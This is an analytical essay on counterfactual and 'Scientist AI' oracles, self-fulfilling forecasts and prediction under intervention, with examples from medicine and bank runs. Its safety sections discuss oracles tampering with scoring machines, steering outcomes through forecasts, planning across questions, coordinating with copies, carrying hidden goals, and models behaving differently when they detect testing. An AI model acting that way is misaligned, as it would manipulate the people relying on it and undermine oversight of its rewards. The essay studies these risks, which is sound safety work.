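Armstrong and O'Rourke intended to remove the oracle's incentive to influence the world by scoring an answer only if nobody reads it. If people read the answer, the reward is zero whatever they do next, and if an erasure hides it, they cannot react to it. The oracle can therefore raise its expected reward only by forecasting the unread outcome more accurately.

The argument has three premises:

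1. The oracle earns nothing from answers that people read.
2. It has no power over the erasure draw or the scoring system.
3. Training produces a system that pursues only its score on the current question.

Designers can meet the first premise by writing a rule that scores only unread forecasts, but their employer can still break it. If a company keeps the oracle whose published forecasts came true and shuts down the others, it is rewarding forecasts that people have read.

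### Power over the draw and the score

If the second premise fails and the oracle has some power over the draw, its incentive depends on which score is used. With a squared-error penalty, an erased answer scores zero at best and a read answer always scores zero, so the oracle would do better by preventing erasures. Armstrong and O'Rourke's recipe also allows a score that adds F², the square of the outcome, to the negative penalty. For the toy company with an unread profit of 6, a correct answer then scores 36 after an erasure and zero otherwise, so the oracle would do better by causing erasures. The best forecast is 6 under both scores, so the choice between them doesn't matter if the oracle can't influence the draw.

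The oracle must also be unable to predict whether the draw will hide its forecast. By 2026, leading AI models often detected when they were being tested and behaved differently, as Yoshua Bengio says in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit. Models detect tests from clues in their input, and a physical random draw made after the answer leaves no such clue. But if the operators never hide forecasts about wars, the subject of the question is a clue that people will read the answer. Never hiding these forecasts violates positivity, so there are no data on what happens when they go unread, and the rule gives the model no incentive to make them accurate or to avoid influencing events.

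Wei Dai changed position on the scoring system. The original text of *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* argues that an oracle cannot manipulate its reward or make self-confirming predictions if its answer goes only to a simple, secure program. Alex Turner objected in the comments that the program runs on a physical machine, which a capable oracle might find a way to tamper with.

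In reply, Dai distinguished two systems that training might produce. One minimises the true distance between its answer and the outcome, and the other minimises the distance the machine records. They behave identically unless one of them tampers with the machine, so ordinary testing can't distinguish them. Dai first thought the system that minimises the true distance would be safe, but then noticed that it could also gain by changing the outcome to match its answer. Designers need what Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent", one that minimises the true distance while treating the outcome as beyond its control, even when it isn't.

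The oracle's answer is hidden during an erasure, so the oracle would need some other way to act in order to tamper with the machine or the outcome. Having one seems unlikely for a small network that outputs one number, but less unlikely for a very capable system running on a computer with undiscovered security flaws.

Dai also lists problems that remain even if the oracle itself cannot tamper with anything:

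- A hostile government or AI might later take control of the scoring. An oracle that predicts this could give answers that benefit whoever will control its reward.
- The oracle might conclude that it is probably in a simulation whose operators will change the reward at some point, and give answers that suit them.
- It might be unable to predict something exactly, and its approximation could be dangerous. A rough prediction of what a person would do might describe someone with the same abilities but different values.
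- Training might produce a system with a different goal from the one that the reward rule expresses. AI safety researchers call this a failure of *inner alignment*.

The first two show that the premise about power is too narrow and needs to cover everyone who might control the score. They matter less when answers are short, because a hostile party could gain far more from an oracle that writes computer programs than from one that forecasts a company's profit to the nearest million.

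### Does training favour planning across questions?

An oracle that optimizes for later scores has an incentive to influence people even if it gets no reward for answers they read. For example, if the operators erase 1% of answers before anyone reads them and score only those, the oracle could distort one answer so that its readers ask easier questions afterwards, which could raise its scores on later erased answers.

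- If an erasure hides the distorted answer, its squared error is 4 points higher. The expected cost is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 points.
- If people read it, the oracle's error on each of the next 100 questions falls by 0.1 points. Only 1% of those answers count, so the expected gain is 0.99 × 100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.099 points.

An oracle gives the accurate answer if it maximizes only its current score, but it gives the distorted answer if it maximizes its total score, because the expected gain is more than twice the loss.

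Rubi and Johannes call an oracle *myopic* if it considers each prediction in isolation. They point out that a non-myopic oracle's behaviour depends on which total it optimises. An oracle that maximises total accuracy gains from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimises total error gains when people stop asking questions.

Commenters on Dai's post debated whether training would produce an oracle that plans across questions. One of them, Ofer, described a simple training procedure that replaces all the model's parameters with random ones after each episode it fails and leaves them alone after each episode it succeeds in. Suppose some models succeed 90% of the time, and others succeed 99% of the time because their answers make later questions easier. The first kind lasts 10 episodes on average and the second kind 100. If the procedure produces both kinds equally often, the second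 kind will be in place about 91% of the time, even though the procedure uses the result of only one episode at a time.

Dai replied that *gradient descent*, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts the parameters after each scored episode, slightly in the direction that would have reduced that episode's error. In the example with 100 later questions, the distorted answer has a higher error whenever it is scored, so each adjustment weakens the distortion. The distorted answer makes the later questions easier, but the adjustments to it don't take that benefit into account. Ofer agreed, and in a note dated 9 November 2019 withdrew the claim that the argument applies to common practical algorithms. Ofer had still expected it to apply to evolutionary algorithms, which keep the more successful of many models and discard the rest.

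Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, raised a different worry, that training might produce a system that plans ahead even if it doesn't reward planning, because such systems may be simpler or easier to find. Dai considered this possible at first, then argued that such a system would probably have parameters that determine how far ahead it plans, and that gradient descent would keep reducing them.

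Hubinger answered that in reinforcement learning, where a system takes many steps in an episode, training discounts later rewards only within the episode. A system that has learned to value later steps might naturally also value steps that come after the episode ends. Dai thought this less relevant to an oracle that gives one answer per episode, but concluded that training can produce the wrong goal in so many ways that researchers should look for a general solution.

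Dai seems right about the distorted answer, but gradient descent discourages planning only when it makes scored answers worse. An oracle would never be penalized if it considered later effects only when choosing between equally accurate answers, or if it could tell which answers will be scored. Rubi and Johannes think the first kind is unlikely and that training may well produce a myopic oracle by default, but they say current methods can't guarantee myopia or test for it.

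### Predicting another world and ignoring one's influence

Even a myopic oracle could use its current answer to influence events. Rubi and Johannes therefore distinguish two properties. A *counterfactual* oracle predicts a world that its answer does not influence. A *consequence-blind* oracle ignores the effects of its answer when choosing it. They compare an oracle that is counterfactual but not consequence-blind to a person who is asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may choose an answer that impresses their real friends.

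The toy market shows how the two properties combine. The company earns 6 if the public sees no forecast, and the fixed point is 10.5.

| World that the oracle predicts | If it ignores the effects of its answer | If it considers them |
|---|---|---|
| One without its influence | It answers 6 | It can work out 6, but may answer something else to influence people |
| The real one | It may still reach 10.5, by modelling a copy of itself that answers the same question | It answers 10.5, and if there were several fixed points it could choose the one that suited it |

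Erasure events train an oracle to predict what happens when nobody reads its answer, but they do not ensure that it ignores the effects of its answers when people do read them. Rubi and Johannes conclude that a counterfactual oracle is safer only to the extent that it is also consequence-blind.

Rubi and Johannes would prefer an oracle that doesn't know it can affect the world at all. To build one, designers would have to find that knowledge inside the model and remove it, or censor the training data so thoroughly that the model could never infer it. Rubi and Johannes warn that the model might infer it from something as basic as the fact that machines can make predictions.

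They are more hopeful about honest reporting. Under a proper scoring rule, a system that always reports its true estimate does as well in training as one that chooses whichever answer will score best. The two differ only when answers affect outcomes. Suppose publishing a forecast of 80% would make the true probability 80%, and publishing 30% would make it 30%. The expected squared errors are 0.16 and 0.21, so the score-maximiser would choose 80%. The honest reporter could give either forecast and would still need some way to choose between them. The score-maximiser needs an extra calculation that doesn't improve its score in training, so training may favour the simpler honest system. This is a reasonable expectation but not a guarantee.

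More speculatively, a myopic oracle could still coordinate with copies of itself. If it reasons that the copies will decide as it does, it might distort its answer to help them and expect them to do the same for it. In training, it could behave exactly like an oracle that ignores the copies. Rubi and Johannes think an oracle that ignores all these forms of influence would be ideal, but they do not expect one to arise by default and know of no training method that makes it more likely.

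### Training on a fixed dataset

Bengio and colleagues try to avoid the problem by ensuring that nothing after the predictor's release affects its training. They fix the dataset in advance and train the predictor to match the Bayesian answer, the probability that follows from the data and an initial set of beliefs called the *prior*. They label the data to distinguish "someone wrote that X is true" from "X is true". They hope the predictor will then learn to explain what people write without adopting the writers' goals.

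LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup correctly. The player can forecast that Brazil will lose and then play badly on purpose. LawZero wants to avoid this incentive to make a forecast come true. A predictor doesn't have it if it never gains from what happens after its forecast.

Above all, training must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of releasing its answers. The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, and later outcomes can enter the data for a future training run as ordinary observations. But developers may not compare several *checkpoints* (versions of the model saved during training) and keep the one whose forecasts were most accurate after release.

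### A hospital can select for influence too

That last rule seems aimed at scheming AI, but it also prevents a mistake that hospitals can make with very simple models. In the radiotherapy example, treatment raised the number of six-month survivors from 20 to 40 among the 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, and left it at 60 among the 100 with slow-growing ones. Suppose two clinics with identical patients each try a different model, and each treats everyone whose predicted chance of survival is at least 50%.

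| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Predicted survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 52% |
| AUC on the old records, when everyone was treated | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Patients who receive radiotherapy | Slow-growing only | Everyone |
| Survivors out of 200 | 80 | 100 |
| AUC after deployment | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The models tie on the old records because both rank patients with slow-growing tumours higher. After deployment, model A has the higher AUC only because of 20 additional deaths. A hospital that keeps the model with the higher AUC therefore selects model A for its influence, although neither model has any goal. If the hospital repeats the comparison every year with new candidates, it does something close to Ofer's training procedure, because it keeps models that make their own predictions come true and replaces the others.

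The fixed-dataset rule would forbid this choice, but it would not make model A safe to use. Model A is better calibrated than model B on the old records, where 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survived, so a fair comparison on fixed data could also favour it. The hospital has to compare how many patients survive with each model to discover that model B is better for them.

The two fields need different rules here. A hospital should choose a model for its good effects on patients, and randomised trials of prediction models exist for that purpose. Bengio and colleagues forbid selecting a predictor for its effects during training, even good ones, because this could teach a capable predictor to pursue them. They leave judgements about effects to separate software around the predictor, whose criteria people can read and audit.

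The rule of scoring only unread forecasts applies only to the training of one predictor. If companies copy the design of whichever predictor had the best public record, or customers abandon the others, the market could still come to favour predictors that influence the outcomes they forecast over several generations.

### A formal test for hidden preferences

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the requirement, which they call *consequence-invariance*. It uses relabellings of possible worlds. A relabelling σ must leave the past unchanged and must not alter the prior probability of any event. Swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss is one example. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

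Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

In other words, it gives the same probability to an event and to the event's relabelled counterpart. A training process is consequence-invariant if it is as likely to turn predictor Q into predictor Q′ as it is to turn the relabelled predictor σQ into σQ′.

They prove that the ideal Bayesian answer is consequence-invariant, but they require this property only of the training process, because a partially trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

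One of their examples is a marker on a number line that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. If the published probability of a step to the right is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the true probability. A predictor that secretly aimed to bring the marker to +5 could announce 75% whenever the marker is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above. Its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, and their expected squared error would be 0.19, lower than the 0.25 for a neutral forecast of 50%.

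Consequence-invariance rules out the predictor that steers towards +5. If left and right are equally likely under the prior, the probability of a step to the right at −3 must equal the probability of a step to the left at +3. This predictor gives 75% for the first and 25% for the second. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor that steers towards 0 passes, because 0 is its own mirror image.

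The protection therefore depends on how many exact symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. A coin toss has a mirror image, but it is hard to say what the mirror image of a war or a bankruptcy would be. For outcomes like these, the safety case seems to depend mostly on the informal rule against rewarding consequences. Bengio and colleagues also say that the formal property is difficult to verify by observing a predictor's behaviour, and they leave its exact relationship to the informal rule for future work.

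### How likely is training to produce a dangerous predictor?

A predictor could still be dangerous by accident. To limit the damage, Bengio and colleagues add a *guardrail*, which uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer, rather than withholding it, would change the chance of a specified harm. This is the effect of changing D from 0 to 1. The system withholds the answer if the increase in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) reaches a set threshold. A rise in the chance of harm from 10% to 30%, for example, increases the log-odds by 1.35.

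A dangerous predictor is one that would get harmful answers past its own guardrail. More exactly, releasing its answers through the guardrail must raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than an acceptable amount, compared with a system that never answers. The main theorem says that, at every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The two factors are:

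- **R_shell** measures how rare dangerous predictors are before training. Sort all the randomly initialised predictors into narrow bands according to their training error, or loss. R_shell is the largest proportion of dangerous predictors in any band.
- **C_bad** is the most that training can multiply that proportion within a band.

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, and training can multiply that proportion by at most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training can multiply it by a billion, the bound is 1 and rules nothing out. The bound holds because the dangerous proportion after training is at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, and therefore also on average across the bands.

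The difficult part is showing that both factors are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot can damage the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 critical messages to each user. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the proportion making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They argue that C_bad should be small because no training signal points towards this rare group.

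The calculation is meant only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. But how reassuring the calculation is depends heavily on that assumption. A single flaw, such as a tendency to underrate slow psychological harm, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 1,000 has that flaw, then one in 1,000 makes all the errors. A hidden goal would be a flaw of this kind, because it could coordinate thousands of errors. Bengio and colleagues reply that the errors must still form a rare pattern, however they arise, and that training does not reward this pattern. The disagreement is therefore about whether one compact mechanism can produce the pattern, and how often training for accurate predictions would lead to such a mechanism.

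The proof requires only that C_bad be finite and that training never reach a kind of predictor that had no chance of arising at the start. To conclude that a real system is safe, one needs a good deal more:

- Both factors must be small for the harm in question.
- The prior must give some probability to a correct causal model of the world, and nobody may have chosen the prior or the data to steer what happens after release.
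- A guardrail based on the ideal Bayesian answer must keep the total risk from all releases acceptable. Limiting the risk of each release does not ensure this, since many small risks can add up.
- Withholding an answer must be the safe option, which it would not be for a hurricane warning.
- The predictor must not interact with others like it, since the theorem covers only one and, as the toy market showed, several can drift to a fixed point together.
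- Nobody may misuse honest answers or build unsafe software around the predictor.

The theorem also measures danger relative to the ideal Bayesian answer, which can be wrong. If a dataset left out the intensive care that pneumonia patients with asthma received, the ideal answer might also be that asthma is protective, and the resulting deaths would not count as danger under the theorem.

### Objections and replies

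*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticises an earlier harm bound that Bengio and others published in 2025. The bound holds only if the system considers the true theory of the world and gives it a prior probability above zero. The paper argues that checking this condition would require checking that the system understands the world well enough to be safe, which the guarantee was supposed to establish. If the condition fails, the bound does not provide even a weaker guarantee.

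The 2026 theorem avoids part of this objection because its proof does not require a true theory. But a similar objection applies to its two factors, which Bengio and colleagues say nobody can calculate directly in practice. Clinical researchers face a similar problem when they assume they have recorded every confounder. They can give reasons for the assumption, and sometimes find evidence against it, but they cannot prove it from their records.

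The same critic points out that no theorem about training can stop someone from turning a predictor into an agent. In principle, a program can simply use the predictor to find which of several actions is most likely to achieve a goal, and then carry it out. When Robert Wiblin put this objection to Bengio in the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio accepted that a predictor can become an agent and said that he now wants to build an agent with similar guarantees. He warned that an agent much more capable than its guardrail could search for actions that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe. He proposes that the predictor estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the system can reject an action when the estimate of harm is unreliable.

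In an excerpt that Wiblin published from the same interview, Bengio says the guarantee is that the AI will not do something bad "of its own accord", and that the guarantee does not cover people who use the AI to do harm. *AI Safety* (2026) similarly describes the design as a complement to safety checks on the whole system, not a replacement for them.

Bengio and colleagues suggest how to look for evidence against their argument. Researchers could train many predictors from different random starting points, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. If they found many in one group, they would refute the claim that such predictors are rare. If they found none, the claim could still be false. A search of a few thousand predictors would probably miss dangerous ones that made up only one in a million, but even that proportion could matter a great deal if the harm were a catastrophe.

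## What is a forecast of a world without the forecast good for?

Suppose an oracle reliably forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer, and has no tendency to manipulate anyone. Its readers still have to decide what to do. Similarly, a doctor who knows a patient's risk without treatment still has to decide whether to treat, though sometimes knowing that risk is enough to make the decision.

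### When one risk is enough

If a patient's untreated risk of a heart attack is 2%, no drug can lower it by more than 2 percentage points. If the drug causes equally serious harm to 3 patients in 100, the patient should refuse it, however well it prevents heart attacks. Van Geloven and colleagues point out in *The risks of risk assessment* that a low untreated risk can be enough to rule out a treatment, whatever its effect. A poor prognosis even with treatment can also be a reason not to treat.

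In other cases the doctor needs the risk under each option. Suppose a prevention programme has one place left and two patients want it.

| Patient | Risk if untreated | Risk if treated | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 18% | 2 points |
| B | 12% | 4% | 8 points |

A doctor who knows only the untreated risks will choose patient A, although patient B would benefit four times as much. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) contrasts choosing people by their risk with choosing them by how much they would benefit, and describes acting on everyone above a risk threshold as pervasive. Knowing only the reduction in risk can also mislead. A fall from 6% to 1% and a fall from 60% to 55% are both 5 percentage points, but a patient might accept an unpleasant treatment for the first and not for the second.

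*Prediction under interventions* means estimating the outcome separately for each action that might be taken, here E[Y | X = x, do(A = 0)] and E[Y | X = x, do(A = 1)]. Van Geloven and colleagues argue that a model meant to guide treatment must do this. A model that predicts risk only under current care can suggest that a high-risk patient needs more treatment, but it doesn't estimate what would happen with that treatment. A low predicted risk, as with QRISK3, may only reflect the treatment that similar patients received.

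Entering a different action into an ordinary model doesn't solve the problem. In a study of Covid-19 deaths among more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom, for example, the model gave smokers a lower risk than otherwise similar non-smokers. The researchers warned against a causal reading, but policymakers at first concluded that smoking was protective, and France nearly left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

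The model also included lung disease, which smoking causes, so it compared smokers with non-smokers whose lungs were equally healthy. This comparison hides the harm smoking does through the lungs, but that alone could not make smoking look protective. The earlier version of the paper by van Geloven and colleagues suggests a second mechanism that could. Non-smokers with lung disease are more likely to have some other cause of it, such as a genetic one, which may also raise their risk of dying from Covid-19. With either mechanism, changing "smoker" to "non-smoker" in the model does not give the risk that a smoker would have had without smoking.

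*Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) treats prediction and decision as separate steps. A model can estimate the likely survival and the likely amount of treatment under each strategy, but even if those estimates are good, someone still has to choose a strategy that fits the budget.

### What readers can do with an unread forecast

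In the earlier vaccination example, the oracle's unread forecast is 30,000 cases, which assumes that officials vaccinate half the city without its help.

If the hospitals can cope with only 25,000 cases, officials can tell from this forecast that the usual measures will not be enough. They can also use it as a baseline. If they respond by vaccinating 90% of the city and 22,000 cases follow, they can compare that number with the forecast of 30,000 and estimate that the forecast prevented 8,000 cases.

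Now suppose the hospitals can cope with 35,000 cases. The officials see the forecast of 30,000, decide that the city doesn't need a campaign, and cancel it. The city then has 40,000 cases. The forecast was correct, but it assumed the campaign that the officials cancelled because of it. People made the same mistake when they considered sending pneumonia patients with asthma home. A low untreated risk can justify doing nothing, but a low unread forecast can only justify adding nothing to what is already planned.

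The oracle's answer to Armstrong and O'Rourke's question about whether a medical treatment will work depends heavily on what people do after an erasure. Suppose a new drug cures 60% of patients and the old one cures 40%. Doctors ask the oracle how many of their next 100 patients will recover, intending to use the new drug if the answer is high enough. If they go back to the old drug whenever the answer is erased, the oracle learns to predict 40. They may then reject the new drug even though they never used it when the answer was erased.

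If they test the new drug after each erasure, the oracle learns to predict 60. To compare the drugs, they could toss a coin after each erasure to choose which one to use, and ask the oracle for a separate forecast for each drug. The erasures would then form a small randomised trial. With an erasure rate of 1%, 1,000 such questions would yield about five scored outcomes for each drug.

Some answers that would be correct if nobody read them are still correct when people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss this for their second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, which chooses from a short list of safe answers that people always read. They call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer when the oracle gives no answer is still the best after it gives one. Suppose people ask which of two companies will earn more, and naming a company raises its profit by 10%. If the companies would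 otherwise earn 25 and 20, naming the second raises its profit only to 22, so the first is the right answer whether or not anyone reads it. If they would earn 25 and 24, naming the second raises its profit to 26.4, so either answer comes true. A ranking made as if nobody would read it is therefore safe to use when the gaps are large compared with the forecast's influence.

### One forecast for each possible answer

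A predictor can instead estimate what would happen after each answer that its operators might publish. Bengio and colleagues design their predictor to answer such questions, and each has a single correct answer, because the question specifies what the public will read. The difficulty arises when the operators have to pick a number to publish. For an event y and background facts x, Bengio and colleagues want the published probability q to satisfy

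q = Q(y | x, do(published answer = q)).

Here Q is the predictor's own estimate. If the operators publish 20%, the predictor's estimate of the chance, given that publication, should also be 20%. This is the fixed-point condition from the toy market, where only a forecast of 10.5 meets it. Bengio and colleagues note that there may be several such forecasts, or none.

Suppose people ask for the chance that a troubled bank will fail this month, and depositors respond as follows.

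| Published chance of failure | Response | Actual chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | Some depositors withdraw their money | 30% |
| Below 50% | Most depositors are reassured | 20% |
| 50% or more | Nearly all depositors withdraw their money | 95% |

The forecast that assumes no one reads it is 30%, which is too high once people do. Two forecasts, 20% and 95%, are honest in the sense that each gives the true chance of failure after its own publication. Among 100 such banks, 20 would fail after the first forecast and 95 after the second, so whoever chooses between them decides whether another 75 fail.

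Accuracy is again a poor guide. The expected squared error is 0.16 for the forecast of 20% and 0.0475 for the forecast of 95%, so a system that published the more accurate of the two would cause the bank run.

Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between forecasts to the *scaffold*, their name for the audited software around the predictor. Acceptable criteria include how closely a forecast meets the condition and the predictor's estimate of the harm from releasing it. Both forecasts meet the condition exactly, so the first criterion can't decide between them. If the designers have specified bank failure as the harm, the second selects the 20% forecast. The guardrail would also reject the 95% forecast, because a rise from 30% to 95% increases the log-odds of failure by about 3.8.

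But someone has to specify what counts as harm. A regulator who believes that the bank is insolvent, and that more new depositors will lose their savings each month it stays open, might prefer the run. An audit can show which criterion the scaffold used, but people can still disagree about whether it was the right one.

### When no forecast is consistent

The treatment guideline in the heart attack example had no fixed point. Suppose its threshold is now 35%, so that any published risk below 35% leads to an actual risk of 40%, and any published risk of 35% or more leads to an actual risk of 20%.

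For such cases, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold can publish the forecast that comes closest to meeting the condition. In whole percentages, this is 34%. If the scaffold publishes 34%, doctors treat nobody and 40% of patients have a heart attack, so the forecast is off by 6 points. If it publishes 35%, only 20% have one, but the forecast is off by 15 points. Choosing the closest forecast looks like a technical matter of rounding, but it is also a choice between these outcomes.

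The plain untreated risk works better here. It is 40%, and after doctors treat everyone, 20% have a heart attack. The forecast is 20 points higher than the eventual rate, but this does no harm, because the guideline is based on the risk without the drug.

The fixed-point theorem rules out such cases unless the response jumps. Jumps are more likely when one person or one guideline determines the response than when many people react at different levels of risk.

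A forecast can also be bad even when it is the only consistent one. In the radiotherapy example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, with a treatment threshold of 50%, the only consistent forecast for patients with fast-growing tumours is 20% survival, the rate that results when the centre refuses to treat them. An honest forecaster can't help these patients by choosing a different single number. Their doctors need two numbers, 40% survival with radiotherapy and 20% without.

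### The same model under two decision rules

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, use a simulation to show how much depends on the rule for choosing a prediction. They started with 569 breast tumour records, each with 30 measurements, and trained a classifier to label them 0 or 1. They then replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones that depended only on the prediction. Outcome 1 had probability α₀ after a prediction of 0, and α₁ after a prediction of 1.

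Next they trained a model on these outcomes with the prediction as an extra input, so it could estimate what would follow from either prediction. They combined this model with each of two decision rules, for many values of α₀ and α₁, and averaged the results over 25 runs. The first rule chooses the prediction most likely to come true, and the second chooses the prediction that makes outcome 1 most likely.

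If α₀ = 0.3, α₁ = 0.6, and outcome 1 is recovery, the rules would give these results with a perfect model.

| Rule | Prediction | Predictions that come true | Patients who recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the prediction most likely to come true | 0 | 70% | 30% |
| Choose the prediction that makes recovery most likely | 1 | 60% | 60% |

The second rule doubles the number of recoveries and loses 10 points of accuracy. Nothing inside the model has changed.

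The second rule can also produce false forecasts. If predicting 0 or 1 always led to the opposite outcome, no prediction could come true, but the second rule would still get outcome 1 every time by always predicting 0. The consistency condition rules this out by requiring a published forecast to match what follows, which limits steering to forecasts that come true.

The tumour records supplied only realistic inputs, so the simulation is not evidence about breast cancer. The influence it demonstrates was also built into it. In practice, developers would first have to find out how outcomes respond to predictions, and most of the paper is about a test for this.

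### What it costs to learn the response

The test assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss and compares the outcomes of the two groups. Comparing a real model's predictions would not work, because a good model gives different predictions to people who already differ. Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²],

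where 3.841 is the critical value of a chi-squared test at the 5% level. With α₀ = 0.3 and α₁ = 0.6, N is about 22. With α₀ = 0.30 and α₁ = 0.32, it is about 4,100. These numbers are optimistic. The formula sets the typical test result exactly at the critical value, so a test of that size would miss a real effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many cases.

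They also applied the test to records from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random. They treated an item's position, left or right, as the "prediction" and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014), but they found no effect in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. This shows that a small influence is hard to detect, but the experiment is weak evidence about how people respond to forecasts, because a position on a page is not a forecast.

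Learning the response is also ethically harder than withholding scores. A holdout patient's doctor sees no score, but a doctor in this test might see a random prediction of death and act on it. A probability forecast needs more groups as well, since publishing 20% may have a different effect from publishing 60%. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that where influence is subtle and testing is too costly or unethical, it may be wrong to deploy a model unless some other method can detect the influence.

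Reusing earlier trials would be cheaper. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses a trial of one model to calculate a range for the average outcome under a new one. It assumes that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one, and that predictions do not change the true answer. Both assumptions are reasonable when a model helps a radiologist recognise pneumonia, where the prediction doesn't change whether the patient has the disease. They fail for the troubled bank, where a forecast of 95% ruins the bank and so becomes correct.

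### Useful knowledge and the power to steer

Each kind of decision calls for a different forecast.

| Decision | Forecast that it needs |
|---|---|
| Whether to do more than usual | The outcome with the forecast withheld |
| Whether to treat at all | The untreated risk, if it is low enough to settle the matter |
| Which treatment or policy to choose | The outcome under each option |
| Whether to publish a forecast, and which one | The outcome after each possible answer, including none |
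| How many beds or staff to prepare | The outcome that will follow, with all influence included |

An unread forecast serves only the first of these well. Its advantage is that it gives operators a single number rather than a list of effects to choose from. The table of depositors' responses is much more useful to a regulator, but it is just as useful to a speculator who would profit from the bank's collapse. The speculator would not have to lie, because the forecast of 95% is consistent.

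Consistency may be only a weak limit on steering. In Bengio and colleagues' marker example, always publishing a 75% chance of a step to the right moves the marker an average of 50 steps to the right in 100 moves, and always publishing 25% moves it an average of 50 steps to the left. An audited scaffold makes the choice of forecast visible, which is an improvement on a choice hidden inside a neural network. But it protects people only if the auditors understand the choice and can overrule whoever benefits from it.

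Often a decision doesn't require knowing how people respond to forecasts. The city's officials need to know how many cases will follow each level of vaccination. To estimate this, a predictor needs to model how the vaccine works and how the disease spreads, but not how to persuade officials. The officials choose the level openly, and they can get the data by varying vaccination instead of publishing random forecasts. The forecast can still affect the number of cases, since people who hear that cases will fall may become less careful. Even so, forecasting the result of each action seems the better approach for most medical and engineering questions, where the outcome depends mainly on what people do.

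A forecast of a world without the forecast doesn't work for a bank run or a share price, where what people believe largely determines the outcome. Operators who want to publish a forecast in these cases can model its influence and accept the power this gives them over the outcome, or they can publish a forecast that assumes nobody will read it, which will be wrong once people do. They can also publish nothing, which would leave the troubled bank with a 30% chance of failure. That is worse than the 20% after a reassuring forecast but far better than the 95% after an alarming one.
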